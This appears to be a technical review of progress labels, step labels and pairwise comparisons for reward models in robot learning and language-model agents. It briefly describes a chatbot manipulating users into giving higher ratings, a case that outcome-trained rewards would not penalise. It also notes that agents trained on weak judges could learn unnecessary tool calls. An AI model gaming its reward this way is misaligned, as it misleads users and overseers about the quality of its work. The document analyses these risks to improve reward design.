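SARM needs a new list of phases and new annotations for every task. *SARM2* replaces these lists with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks, such as picking, placing, pouring, folding and sweeping, plus a class for everything else. The researchers selected the actions from 200 hours of annotated video covering 100 tasks. One network recognises the current action, and another uses that prediction to help estimate progress on the whole task.

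A shared action label carries less information than a label for a phase of a particular task. When a robot clears ten plates from a table, it picks up a plate ten times, and the label "picking" doesn't show which plate the robot has reached. The progress network has to infer that from the images. The network's accuracy in identifying the current action also varied between tasks, from 98% in T-shirt folding to 71% in setting a table and 58% in putting away an umbrella.

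The progress label has changed as well. SARM2 predicts the share of the run that remains, written as a negative number:

$$-\frac{T-t}{T}=\frac{t}{T}-1$$

This is the elapsed-time label minus 1, so it has the same inconsistency. Once both robots hold the cup, the fast one gets −0.40 and the slow one −0.20, although both have 40 frames left. The paper's reason for using this target is that it is easier to fine-tune on robot runs of varying length. Phase information now helps the network predict the label but no longer corrects it.

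Even so, action recognition appears to help. On held-out demonstrations of ten tasks, the mean squared error was 0.034 without it, 0.026 when the network received the predicted action as an extra input, and 0.020 when the action also determined which parts of the network made the prediction. The 80% reduction in error over the strongest baselines claimed in the abstract roughly matches the gap to general-purpose models that had no training on these tasks. Compared with ReWiND, which had an error of 0.036, the reduction is about 44%.

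#### Rating short stretches of a run

Before using SARM2 to train a robot, the researchers adapted it to the robot's own mistakes. They recorded about 100 runs per task, cut them into stretches and labelled each one as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. This took two to three hours per task.

These ratings can capture quality within a phase. In a whiteboard-cleaning task, the robot sometimes held the board by the lower bar of its stand, so the board wobbled with every stroke. The board still got cleaner, but the annotators labelled these stretches as adjustment, which earns no reward. After training, the robot stopped using that grip. With elapsed-time labels, the same behaviour would have counted as progress.

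The robot then practiced for three rounds. In each round, it attempted the task, a reward model scored the attempts, and the policy trained on the scores. The table compares three sources of reward on real robots. Robometer is the general-purpose model of Liang and colleagues, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same labelled runs.

| Source of reward | Shorts from flat | Shorts from crumpled | Whiteboard |
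|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| Success or failure only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Fine-tuned Robometer | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

SARM2 did best in all three columns, but with so few trials, a gap like 8 against 5 is weak evidence by itself. Its weakest result was on crumpled shorts. According to the paper, the model often can't detect whether an attempt has made the shorts any flatter, so the reward stays level or becomes noisy during flattening. Identifying the flattening phase doesn't solve this, because the difficulty is measuring progress within it.

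### Adding comparisons to progress labels

Robometer combines elapsed-time progress with comparisons between runs and uses no phase labels, so its experiments show what comparisons add to a progress model. Its dataset contains more than a million runs from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people and simulated robots. The dataset includes many failed runs by design, and these have no progress labels.

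The model is a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text together. From a task instruction and up to two videos, it produces three outputs. The first estimates progress at each frame of the first video, the second estimates whether the task is complete at that frame, and the third predicts which video shows the better attempt. The training loss is the sum of the losses for these outputs. During comparison training, both videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length to predict which is better.

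#### Who made the comparisons

No person compared pairs of videos for this dataset. Liang and colleagues generated the answers automatically in three ways.

- If two runs have the same instruction but different recorded outcomes or progress scores, the more successful run wins.
- If two runs have different instructions, the program picks one of the instructions, and the run that belongs to it wins. The other run gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
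- If one video is a normal stretch of a demonstration and the other plays part of it backwards, the normal one wins. The reversed part gets falling progress labels.

These comparisons contain less information than a careful rater could give. A preference based on outcomes doesn't show why one run failed. Two failures without scores can't form a pair, so the comparisons don't show whether a robot that grasps the cup and drops it did better than one that never found it.

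The comparisons also constrain the step scores less directly than in the standard method, because a separate output predicts the human's choice. They affect the progress scores only because the two outputs share a network, or because some pairs also have progress labels.

#### What the comparisons add

Liang and colleagues trained versions of the model with and without comparisons. They tested them on runs from scenes outside the training data, including some with types of robot that were not in the training data either. One measure is the correlation between predicted progress and time within successful runs. The other, Kendall's tau, measures how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. It is 1 if every pair of attempts is in the right order and 0 if equal numbers of pairs are in the right and wrong order.

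| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress, comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, the ranking scores mean that the model orders about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. Comparisons considerably improved the ranking of whole attempts but barely changed the correlation with time, which was already high. That correlation is a poor test of whether a model has learned phases, because a model that only counted frames would score a perfect 1.

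In simulation, agents learned two tasks faster with the full model than with versions trained without failed runs or without comparisons. Liang and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can eventually learn from success or failure alone, so this experiment measures learning speed, not whether comparisons let an agent learn a harder task.

The real-robot experiments compared Robometer with other reward models, but did not test a version trained without pairwise comparisons. In one experiment, a robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of training with Robometer, compared with 55% with a rival model, RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and ended at 20% with RoboReward. A separate vision-language model had first divided that task into stages. Robometer then judged when each stage was complete, and the robot moved on to the next.

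### Labelling the direction of progress

Event2Reward, by Nie and colleagues, adds a label called a progress relation. It records which of two moments in the same run has more progress, or that their progress is about equal. If the robot drops the cup, the annotator marks a moment before the drop and some moments after it, and labels the earlier moment as having more progress.

A progress relation is also a pairwise comparison, but it compares two items from the same run by how far the task has got. A robot that drops the cup, picks it up again and finishes may win every whole-run comparison with a failed run, but those comparisons don't show when it lost progress. A progress relation provides this information by constraining the progress score at those moments.

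The researchers use four kinds of event.

| Event | What the relation requires |
|---|---|
| Stall | Progress stays within 0.02 of its earlier value |
| Loss and recovery | Progress is lower during the loss than before or after it |
| No further progress | Progress never rises above its earlier value |
| Loss without recovery | Progress falls and stays lower |

For a loss without recovery, the training loss is

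$$\big[\max(0,\;p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}+0.1)\big]^2$$

Suppose the model predicts 0.60 before the drop and 0.55 after it. The prediction decreases, as it should, but by 0.05 less than the required 0.1, so the loss is 0.05², or 0.0025. The loss would be zero if the later prediction were 0.50 or lower. The 0.1 is a training setting, not a measurement of the drop as a tenth of the task.

Relations give only directions, so Nie and colleagues also set the overall scale with elapsed-time labels on successful runs without such events. Training on relations alone had produced scores that hardly varied within a run. On held-out simulated runs with an unrecovered loss, a model trained on both kinds of label satisfied 54% of the relations, compared with 42% for a model trained on elapsed time alone.

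#### What the labels cost

Nie and colleagues started with about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, almost two thirds of which were failures. A language model and a person independently annotated every run they kept. Of the 8,146 runs in the comparison described earlier, 1,370 went to a third reviewer. The reviewers upheld the human annotation in 1,079 cases and the language model's in 230. Using the language model alone would have left wrong annotations on roughly one run in seven.

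Adding a new task takes much less labelling. For each real-robot task, the researchers adapted the model using five clean successes and five flawed runs, and marking the events in the flawed runs took about a minute. The large dataset may also matter less than its size suggests. On ten simulated tasks, leaving it out lowered the final success rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points when the model still had labelled runs from those tasks.

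#### Relations against outcome comparisons

Nie and colleagues made the most direct comparison of labels, in simulation. They started with one model trained on elapsed time and continued training it in several ways. They then used each version to train agents on four tasks, repeating the training five times. The table gives the average success rate over the course of training.

| Labels in continued training | Average success rate |
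|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19.6% |
| Elapsed time and comparisons between runs | 19.4% |
| Elapsed time and progress relations | 36.7% |

The comparisons and the relations came from the same additional runs. Training on the mixture of video clips used for relations, but without the relation loss, gave a success rate of 19.1%, so the benefit came from the relations rather than the extra footage.

Nie and colleagues report that the model trained on comparisons predicted held-out pairs with high accuracy, yet agents trained with it did no better than those trained with elapsed time alone. Each pair matched a success with a failure on the same task, and the recorded outcomes supplied the label. A model can get such pairs right by looking only at how a run ends, like the outcome-only model in the shelf-wiping example.

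In this experiment, comparisons based on outcomes added nothing useful. The experiment doesn't show what people would have added by comparing two failed runs, or two successes of different quality. As in Robometer, the agent trained on the progress output while a separate output predicted the comparisons, so the comparisons affected the reward only indirectly.

It doesn't necessarily contradict the gains that Liang and colleagues found from comparisons. Some of their pairs came with new progress labels, such as falling values for reversed video, which could account for part of the benefit. They also mainly measured how well the model ranked attempts, which can improve even if the rewards given during a run do not.

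#### Results with complete systems

Nie and colleagues tested the whole system on real robots after 30 minutes of training, with three training runs per task. The table gives average success rates for three precise insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, and three object-handling tasks.

| Reward | Insertion | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
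| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Both reward models were trained on the same ten runs of each task, but they differ in their underlying network and earlier training data, so the relations alone may not explain the gap on real robots. Only the simulated experiment isolates the effect of label type.

A progress reward can also lower an agent's success rate. In one group of ten simulated tasks, agents trained only on success or failure succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 56% for those that used Robometer and 76% for those that used Event2Reward. Engineers should therefore also test an agent trained without progress rewards.

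### Choosing which labels to add

The comparisons in Robometer and Event2Reward came from recorded outcomes, existing scores or edited video. None of these experiments used people's choices between two runs, so we still don't know how much phase labels would add to good human comparisons, or how many fewer comparisons would be needed with them.

The choice of label should depend on which test the reward model failed. If its reward changes at the wrong moments, labeling phase boundaries addresses the problem directly. If it fails to detect dropped cups, adding a few progress relations on failed runs is probably the easiest fix to try. If it doesn't distinguish a firm grip from a loose one, neither label will help much, and engineers should collect ratings of short stretches or human comparisons within the phase. To detect phases done in the wrong order, they would also need runs with that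 mistake. The SARM procedure discards such runs when part of the sequence is missing, and elapsed time can't label them correctly.

| Label | Meaning of "learning the phases" | Annotation cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Rough partial credit | None for runs known to be successful | The same state gets different labels, and stalls count as progress |
| Phase boundaries for one task | Boundaries and the usual order | Start and end frames of every phase, in 700 runs for T-shirts | Partial credit follows average duration, and each new task needs new labels |
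| Actions shared between tasks | Boundaries | 200 hours of annotated video, reusable across tasks | Recognition is poor on some tasks, and repeated actions look alike |
| Ratings of short stretches | Quality within a phase and lost progress | Two to three hours per 100 runs | Small improvements, as in flattening cloth, are hard to judge |
| Comparisons from recorded outcomes | Partial credit between whole runs | None if outcomes are on record | They don't show when a run gained or lost progress |
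| Progress relations | Direction of partial credit within a run | About a minute for five runs, after a large initial dataset | They give no amounts, so another label must set the scale |

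## Adding step and milestone judgements for language models

Suppose someone asks a language model what three people pay in total if each buys a £12 train ticket and a £5 museum ticket. One answer has 12 + 5 = 16, followed by a correct multiplication, 3 × 16 = 48. Another has 12 + 5 = 17, but then 3 × 17 = 41. A rater would prefer an answer with the correct total, £51, to either of these, but neither comparison would show which step was wrong. The usual reward model for text doesn't show this either, because it gives the whole answer a single score.

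The problem is worse for agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as search engines or calendars. A single run may include dozens of calls, and one bad call can spoil it. As in robotics, engineers can add labels that give more detail about where a run went wrong. An outcome label records whether the final result is right, and a step label records whether one step is.

### Two experiments on mathematics

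In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared outcome labels with step labels on grade-school maths problems. Their outcome model, trained on 96 sampled solutions per problem, predicted after each step whether the final answer would be right. A program labelled these solutions by checking their final answers. Their step model predicted whether all the steps so far were right. People labelled its training data by marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels.

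The team then used each reward model to choose among 96 new solutions to each test problem. The chosen answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome model and 14.1% with the step model. Among chosen solutions with the right answer, 4.4% contained a reasoning mistake with the outcome model and 3.5% with the step model, compared with 11.4% when the team chose by majority vote. The annotators disagreed so often that the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is weak evidence of a real difference. The step model also started from the outcome model's parameters, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

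The outcome model's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time but matched outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. This gap is partly unavoidable. Before a mistake happens, the steps don't show that the solution will fail, so the model predicts success, which matches the step label but not the outcome label. But Uesato and colleagues found similar results for the last step alone, where there are no later mistakes to predict. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer itself.

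They also warn that the result may be specific to maths, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour may improve the outcome, as when a chatbot manipulates users into giving it higher ratings. Training on outcomes would then not teach a reward model to mark the bad steps down.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Its step model learned from about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions. When the model chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. The outcome model did only slightly better than majority voting.

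These two models learned from different solutions, so the team ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained one model on step labels and two on outcome labels. The step labels gave better results at every dataset size. However, they came from the large step model in the first experiment, because human labels would have cost too much. That model also produced one of the two sets of outcome labels. This set worked better than the one based on checking the final answer, probably because the model rejected solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

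| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues, large | Lightman and colleagues, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | Competition maths |
| Source of step labels | People | People | A large reward model |
| Solutions with step labels | 1,560 | 75,000 | 1 to 200 per problem |
| Solutions with outcome labels | 96 per problem | 100 per problem | The same as for step labels |
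| Result | Similar final accuracy | Step labels better | Step labels better at every size |

Lightman and colleagues argue that the two studies are compatible. In their small experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues made. Harder problems may also matter, because if most solutions contain a mistake, learning that another one is wrong provides little information.

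Neither team trained its reward models on pairwise comparisons. Each label described one solution or one step, so the experiments show what step information adds to outcome labels, but not what it would add to pairwise comparisons.

### Asking people to label steps

Lightman and colleagues had people label each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step is correct and makes progress towards the solution, while a neutral step is correct but makes no progress. This distinction is useful for phases because a model that only checks correctness won't penalise an agent that keeps restating what it knows. In the first round of labelling, some solutions got stuck in long sequences of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but led nowhere, much like the robot that holds the cup without moving on.

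Both teams used labels only to locate the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) does the same, because it may be unclear what counts as a correct step once an earlier one is wrong. In the ticket problem, 3 × 16 = 48 is correct arithmetic based on a wrong number. Stopping at the first mistake loses more information when the labels are for an agent, which might send a badly formed search request, read the error message and fix the request. A label that stops at the first request doesn't distinguish this agent from one that repeats the same request ten times.

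Step labels also require a rule for combining step scores into one score for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the predicted probabilities that each step is correct. If every step has a probability of 0.98, a 10-step solution scores 0.82 and a 30-step solution scores 0.55, although their steps are equally likely to be correct. With this rule, a reward model can score a short run higher than a longer one that completes more phases.

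Choosing which solutions to label reduces the number of labels needed. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed people solutions that the current step model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the model must have misjudged at least one step in them. In the small experiment, where the large model did the labelling, random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels to get the same result.

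### Continuing many times from a step

A program can estimate how good a step is by having a language model finish the task many times from that point. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step's value is 0.75. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) produces step labels this way without human annotation and reports that they correlate strongly with human labels.

Suppose the values after the four steps of a solution are 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.10. The third step made no progress, and the fourth was probably a mistake. The differences between successive values are estimates of the advantages that Jia and colleagues analyse. But with eight continuations per step, each value has a standard error of up to 0.18, so the final drop is visible but the rise from 0.50 to 0.60 could easily be noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 100 continuations per step.

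Labelling steps this way takes a lot of computation. With eight continuations from each of ten steps, a model has to generate 80 extra solutions (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*). In that paper's experiments, collecting the data and training the model took about 39 times as much computation as training on outcome labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) saves some of this computation by using a binary search to find the first mistake. If some continuations from the middle of a solution succeed, the search moves to the second half, and if none do, it moves to the first half. A 16-step solution then needs about four checks instead of 16.

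The estimates also depend on the model that writes the continuations. A weak model may fail from a good step, which makes the step look bad. Some methods instead mark a step as good if any continuation succeeds, but a lucky continuation can then make a bad step look good. Even an accurate value measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step was right. A strong model may later correct an error such as 12 + 5 = 16, so the wrong step keeps a high value.

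For an agent, every continuation must start from the same state of the world. This is easy in a simulator that can save its state, but some real actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### Reading step rewards out of a whole-answer model

Yuan and colleagues avoid both step labels and continuations by changing the form of the reward model. They start with two copies of a language model. One, the reference, stays fixed, and training changes the other. The reward for an answer $y$ compares the probabilities that the trained copy, $\pi$, and the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, assign to it:

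$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The second equality holds because a language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. Training uses only the total, but each term in the sum is a score for one token. Training on pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on preferences.

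Let $q_t$ be the sum of the scores up to token $t$. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big]$$

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer. To see why, note that $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is just $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Split each probability into one part for the opening and one for the continuation. Averaging over the reference model's continuations multiplies each term by the reference probability of that continuation, which cancels the same factor in the denominator. The trained model's probabilities for the continuations remain, and they add up to 1. Only the ratio for the opening is left, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$.

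The opening's score therefore summarises how the answer might end, much as a value estimated from continuations does, but without generating any. The score $q_t$ lies between the average reward and the best possible one, and a smaller $\beta$ moves it towards the best. For example, with $\beta=1$, two equally likely endings with rewards of 0 and 2 give 1.43, compared with an average of 1.

#### What the derivation assumes

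The equation holds for any two language models with the same possible outputs, including badly trained ones. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the model's own rewards for whole answers, but those rewards may be wrong, especially for answers unlike those in the dataset.

For example, suppose an answer has two steps, and the reference model gets each right half the time. Two trained models assign these probabilities to the right steps, with $\beta=1$:

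| | First step right | Second step right, after a right first step | Step scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.59, 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.18, 0.59 | 0.77 |

Both models give the fully correct answer the same total but differ in which step they weight more. If the dataset compares this answer only with answers that get the first step wrong, the two models can fit it equally well. A comparison with an answer that goes wrong at the second step would distinguish them, because Model 1 predicts that raters prefer the correct answer 60% of the time and Model 2 predicts 90%.

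There is also a close link to potential shaping. *From r to Q* (2024) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, use the same set-up, and *2D-DPO* (2024) sets out the algebra, from which it follows that

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a penalty for departing from the reference model, and $V^*$ is the value of the text so far under that objective. The token scores are the true rewards plus potential-based shaping. They don't identify when the true reward arrives, but in principle they give credit or blame as soon as a token changes the answer's prospects. When raters compare two answers to the same prompt, the starting value $V^*(s_0)$ cancels.

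This derivation holds only if the current text and the chosen token determine the next state. They do when a model writes an answer alone, but not when an agent uses a search engine, because the agent doesn't choose what the search returns. If the search finds nothing, the agent's chance of success falls even though no token it wrote caused the fall, and the simple formula has no term for that change.

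*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the Bradley–Terry model for tokens is equivalent to a model in which raters choose by regret. This fits the earlier finding that regret and summed reward predict the same choices between whole runs from the same start, at least when chance plays no part.

#### Do the step scores find mistakes?

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, cites *From r to Q* as showing that DPO can assign credit to individual tokens. Yuan and colleagues trained several versions of a reward model on about 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, using a program to check the answers. They used the lowest step score in each solution to choose among up to 64 solutions. The version trained with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions picked a correct one 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for their own reimplementation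 of *Math-Shepherd*. Adding step labels made from continuations brought no further gain, though they caution that noise in those labels may be the reason.

However, choosing a good solution doesn't require knowing where the bad ones fail. Gao and colleagues tested both abilities. They trained models using DPO, the outcome-label version of Yuan and colleagues' method, and a new method that labels the answer up to each token with the final outcome. The table gives the percentage correct for choosing solutions and, for finding mistakes, the F1 score (out of 100) on ProcessBench, a test of locating errors in written solutions.

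| Training method | Choosing, small model | Finding mistakes, small model | Choosing, larger model | Finding mistakes, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Outcome label on the total | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Outcome label at every token | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

The small model has 0.6 billion parameters and the larger one has 8 billion. With the larger model, the three methods choose solutions equally well, but the new method is better at finding mistakes. Gao and colleagues argue that training on the total only weakly determines how that total is divided among tokens, so the scores can reflect formatting or other features that accompany success. The ProcessBench solutions are also formatted differently from the training solutions, so the test measures both finding mistakes and coping with an unfamiliar format.

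In a further test on the small model, giving more weight to the early part of each answer raised the score for finding mistakes from 39.1 to 40.1, while giving more weight to the later part lowered it to 37.2. Both changes had the opposite effect on choosing solutions. Engineers who check only how well a reward model ranks whole answers could therefore pick the version that is worse at finding mistakes.

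These results also help explain the earlier finding of Uesato and colleagues. Their outcome model had to predict success after every step, so training constrained its score at each one. A reward model that learns from pairwise comparisons and outputs a score only at the last token lacks this constraint, so there is less reason to expect it to track the steps.

Adding step scores can fail to improve training if the scores are bad. When Gao and colleagues trained the small model with reinforcement learning, using answer checks alone gave an average accuracy of 14.5%. Adding step scores from DPO gave 14.0%, and adding those from the new method gave 16.3%.

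### Comparing alternative next steps

People can also provide step information through pairwise comparisons if both items start with the same text. Suppose an agent has to look up a train and email the times to a colleague. In run A, it finds the direct train and writes a clear email. In run B, it finds a slow train and writes a muddled email. Raters prefer A 88% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry model the returns differ by 2. The lookup could account for both points, the email could account for both, or each could account for one. More comparisons of A and B would make the estimate of the total difference more precise but would not show how to divide it between the two steps.

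We can now save run A just after the lookup and generate two emails from there, one clear and one muddled. Both versions of the run contain the same lookup, so its reward cancels when raters compare them. If raters prefer the clear email 73% of the time, its reward is 1 point higher. If rewards add up, the better lookup must account for the other point.

A dataset of whole runs could contain the same pair by chance, but two separately generated 30-step runs will hardly ever share 29 steps. Differences in those steps can cut a 73% preference to about 54%, as in the earlier example, and detecting the weaker preference takes roughly 30 times as many answers.

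Raters can compare only the two candidate next steps, or they can read both continuations to the end. Comparing only the steps is faster, but raters have to guess where each one will lead. For example, a clarifying question may look like a wasted turn until the user answers it. Reading both continuations removes the guesswork but brings back noise from the later steps, unless engineers generate several continuations of each step.

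Comparing continuations of the same opening can't reveal a constant added to all their rewards. Comparing clips from the same phase has the same limitation. Engineers should therefore keep some comparisons of whole runs to constrain the total rewards.

Collecting alternatives at every step can be tedious. Lightman and colleagues did this in their first round, though their labellers marked each alternative separately instead of comparing them. Many alternatives were nearly the same, and labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. The team stopped collecting alternatives this way after about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the final dataset. It makes more sense to branch only where the choice matters, such as at the start of a phase or where the current reward models disagree.

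Researchers can build some of these pairs automatically from known correct answers. *ToolRM* (2025) builds a test set for tool-using models by pairing the correct response from an existing benchmark with an incorrect response from a failed run. In complex tasks, it is hard to identify which tool call caused the failure, so the test set uses the whole incorrect turn (everything the agent does before the user speaks again). Such a pair shows which turn contains the mistake but not which call caused it.

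### Judging whole runs by agents

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing reward models compare whole agent runs. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of runs on the same task, averaging 10.6 turns with a maximum of 64. The tasks cover planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests and recognising when no tool will help. Most of the runs came directly from language-model agents. To make the remaining pairs harder, the researchers or their programs introduced a specific fault, such as ignoring a budget or repeating a failed call.

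Language models also supplied the labels. Three of them scored each run from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and a separate check compared the two runs directly. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.86 on refusals and 0.71 on planning, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that the questions have reasonably clear answers, but the reported figures don't measure how well the people agreed with the language models' labels.

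The best system averaged 70% accuracy across the task types, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows accuracy by number of turns for language models acting as judges, which read both runs together, and for scalar reward models, which score each run separately.

| Turns | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
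| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

On the longest runs, the scalar models did barely better than guessing. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily with length, partly because the shortest runs come mainly from tasks where no tool will help, which many of the models found hard. Runs with the same number of turns also vary in how much text they contain. The judges do worse as the text gets longer, and their accuracy collapses above 32,000 tokens. The longest single run has fewer than 30,000 tokens, so only two runs read together can exceed 32,000, and there are probably few such pairs. These accuracies may already be out of date, because stronger models have appeared since the researchers tested GPT-5 and its contemporaries.

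When a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. They also favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls, and they credited agents for retrying a failed call without changing anything. An agent trained on such judgements could learn to take unnecessary actions instead of moving to the next phase.

Even imperfect judgements of whole runs can help choose between finished attempts. Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task in a separate tool-use benchmark, and a program scored the attempts. Picking at random gave 49.3%, and always picking the best would have given 61.5%. The best judge reached 55.1%, about half of the possible gain, while a scalar reward model reached 52.1%, about a quarter. The experiment didn't test whether the same models could guide an agent during a run.

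For some tasks, a program can measure partial success. *AgentRM* (2025) samples 16 complete runs for each training task and labels each run with the environment's progress score. It then trains a reward model with the log-ratio method to predict that score and reads out a reward for each action. These labels are more informative than success or failure because they give credit to runs that stop partway. But each label still covers a whole run, so dividing credit among the actions depends on the same assumptions as before.

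Milestone labels give more direct information. They record whether and when the agent reached a checkpoint in the task, such as "found the direct train" or "sent the email to the right person". The planning criteria of Wang and colleagues come close to this. The judge lists the subtasks, marks each as correct, missing, redundant or done with the wrong tool or settings, and cites the messages that support the verdict, but the pairwise label records only which run was better. Engineers who build training data this way should keep the subtask verdicts and message numbers, have people check a sample of them, and train the reward model on them alongside the comparisons.
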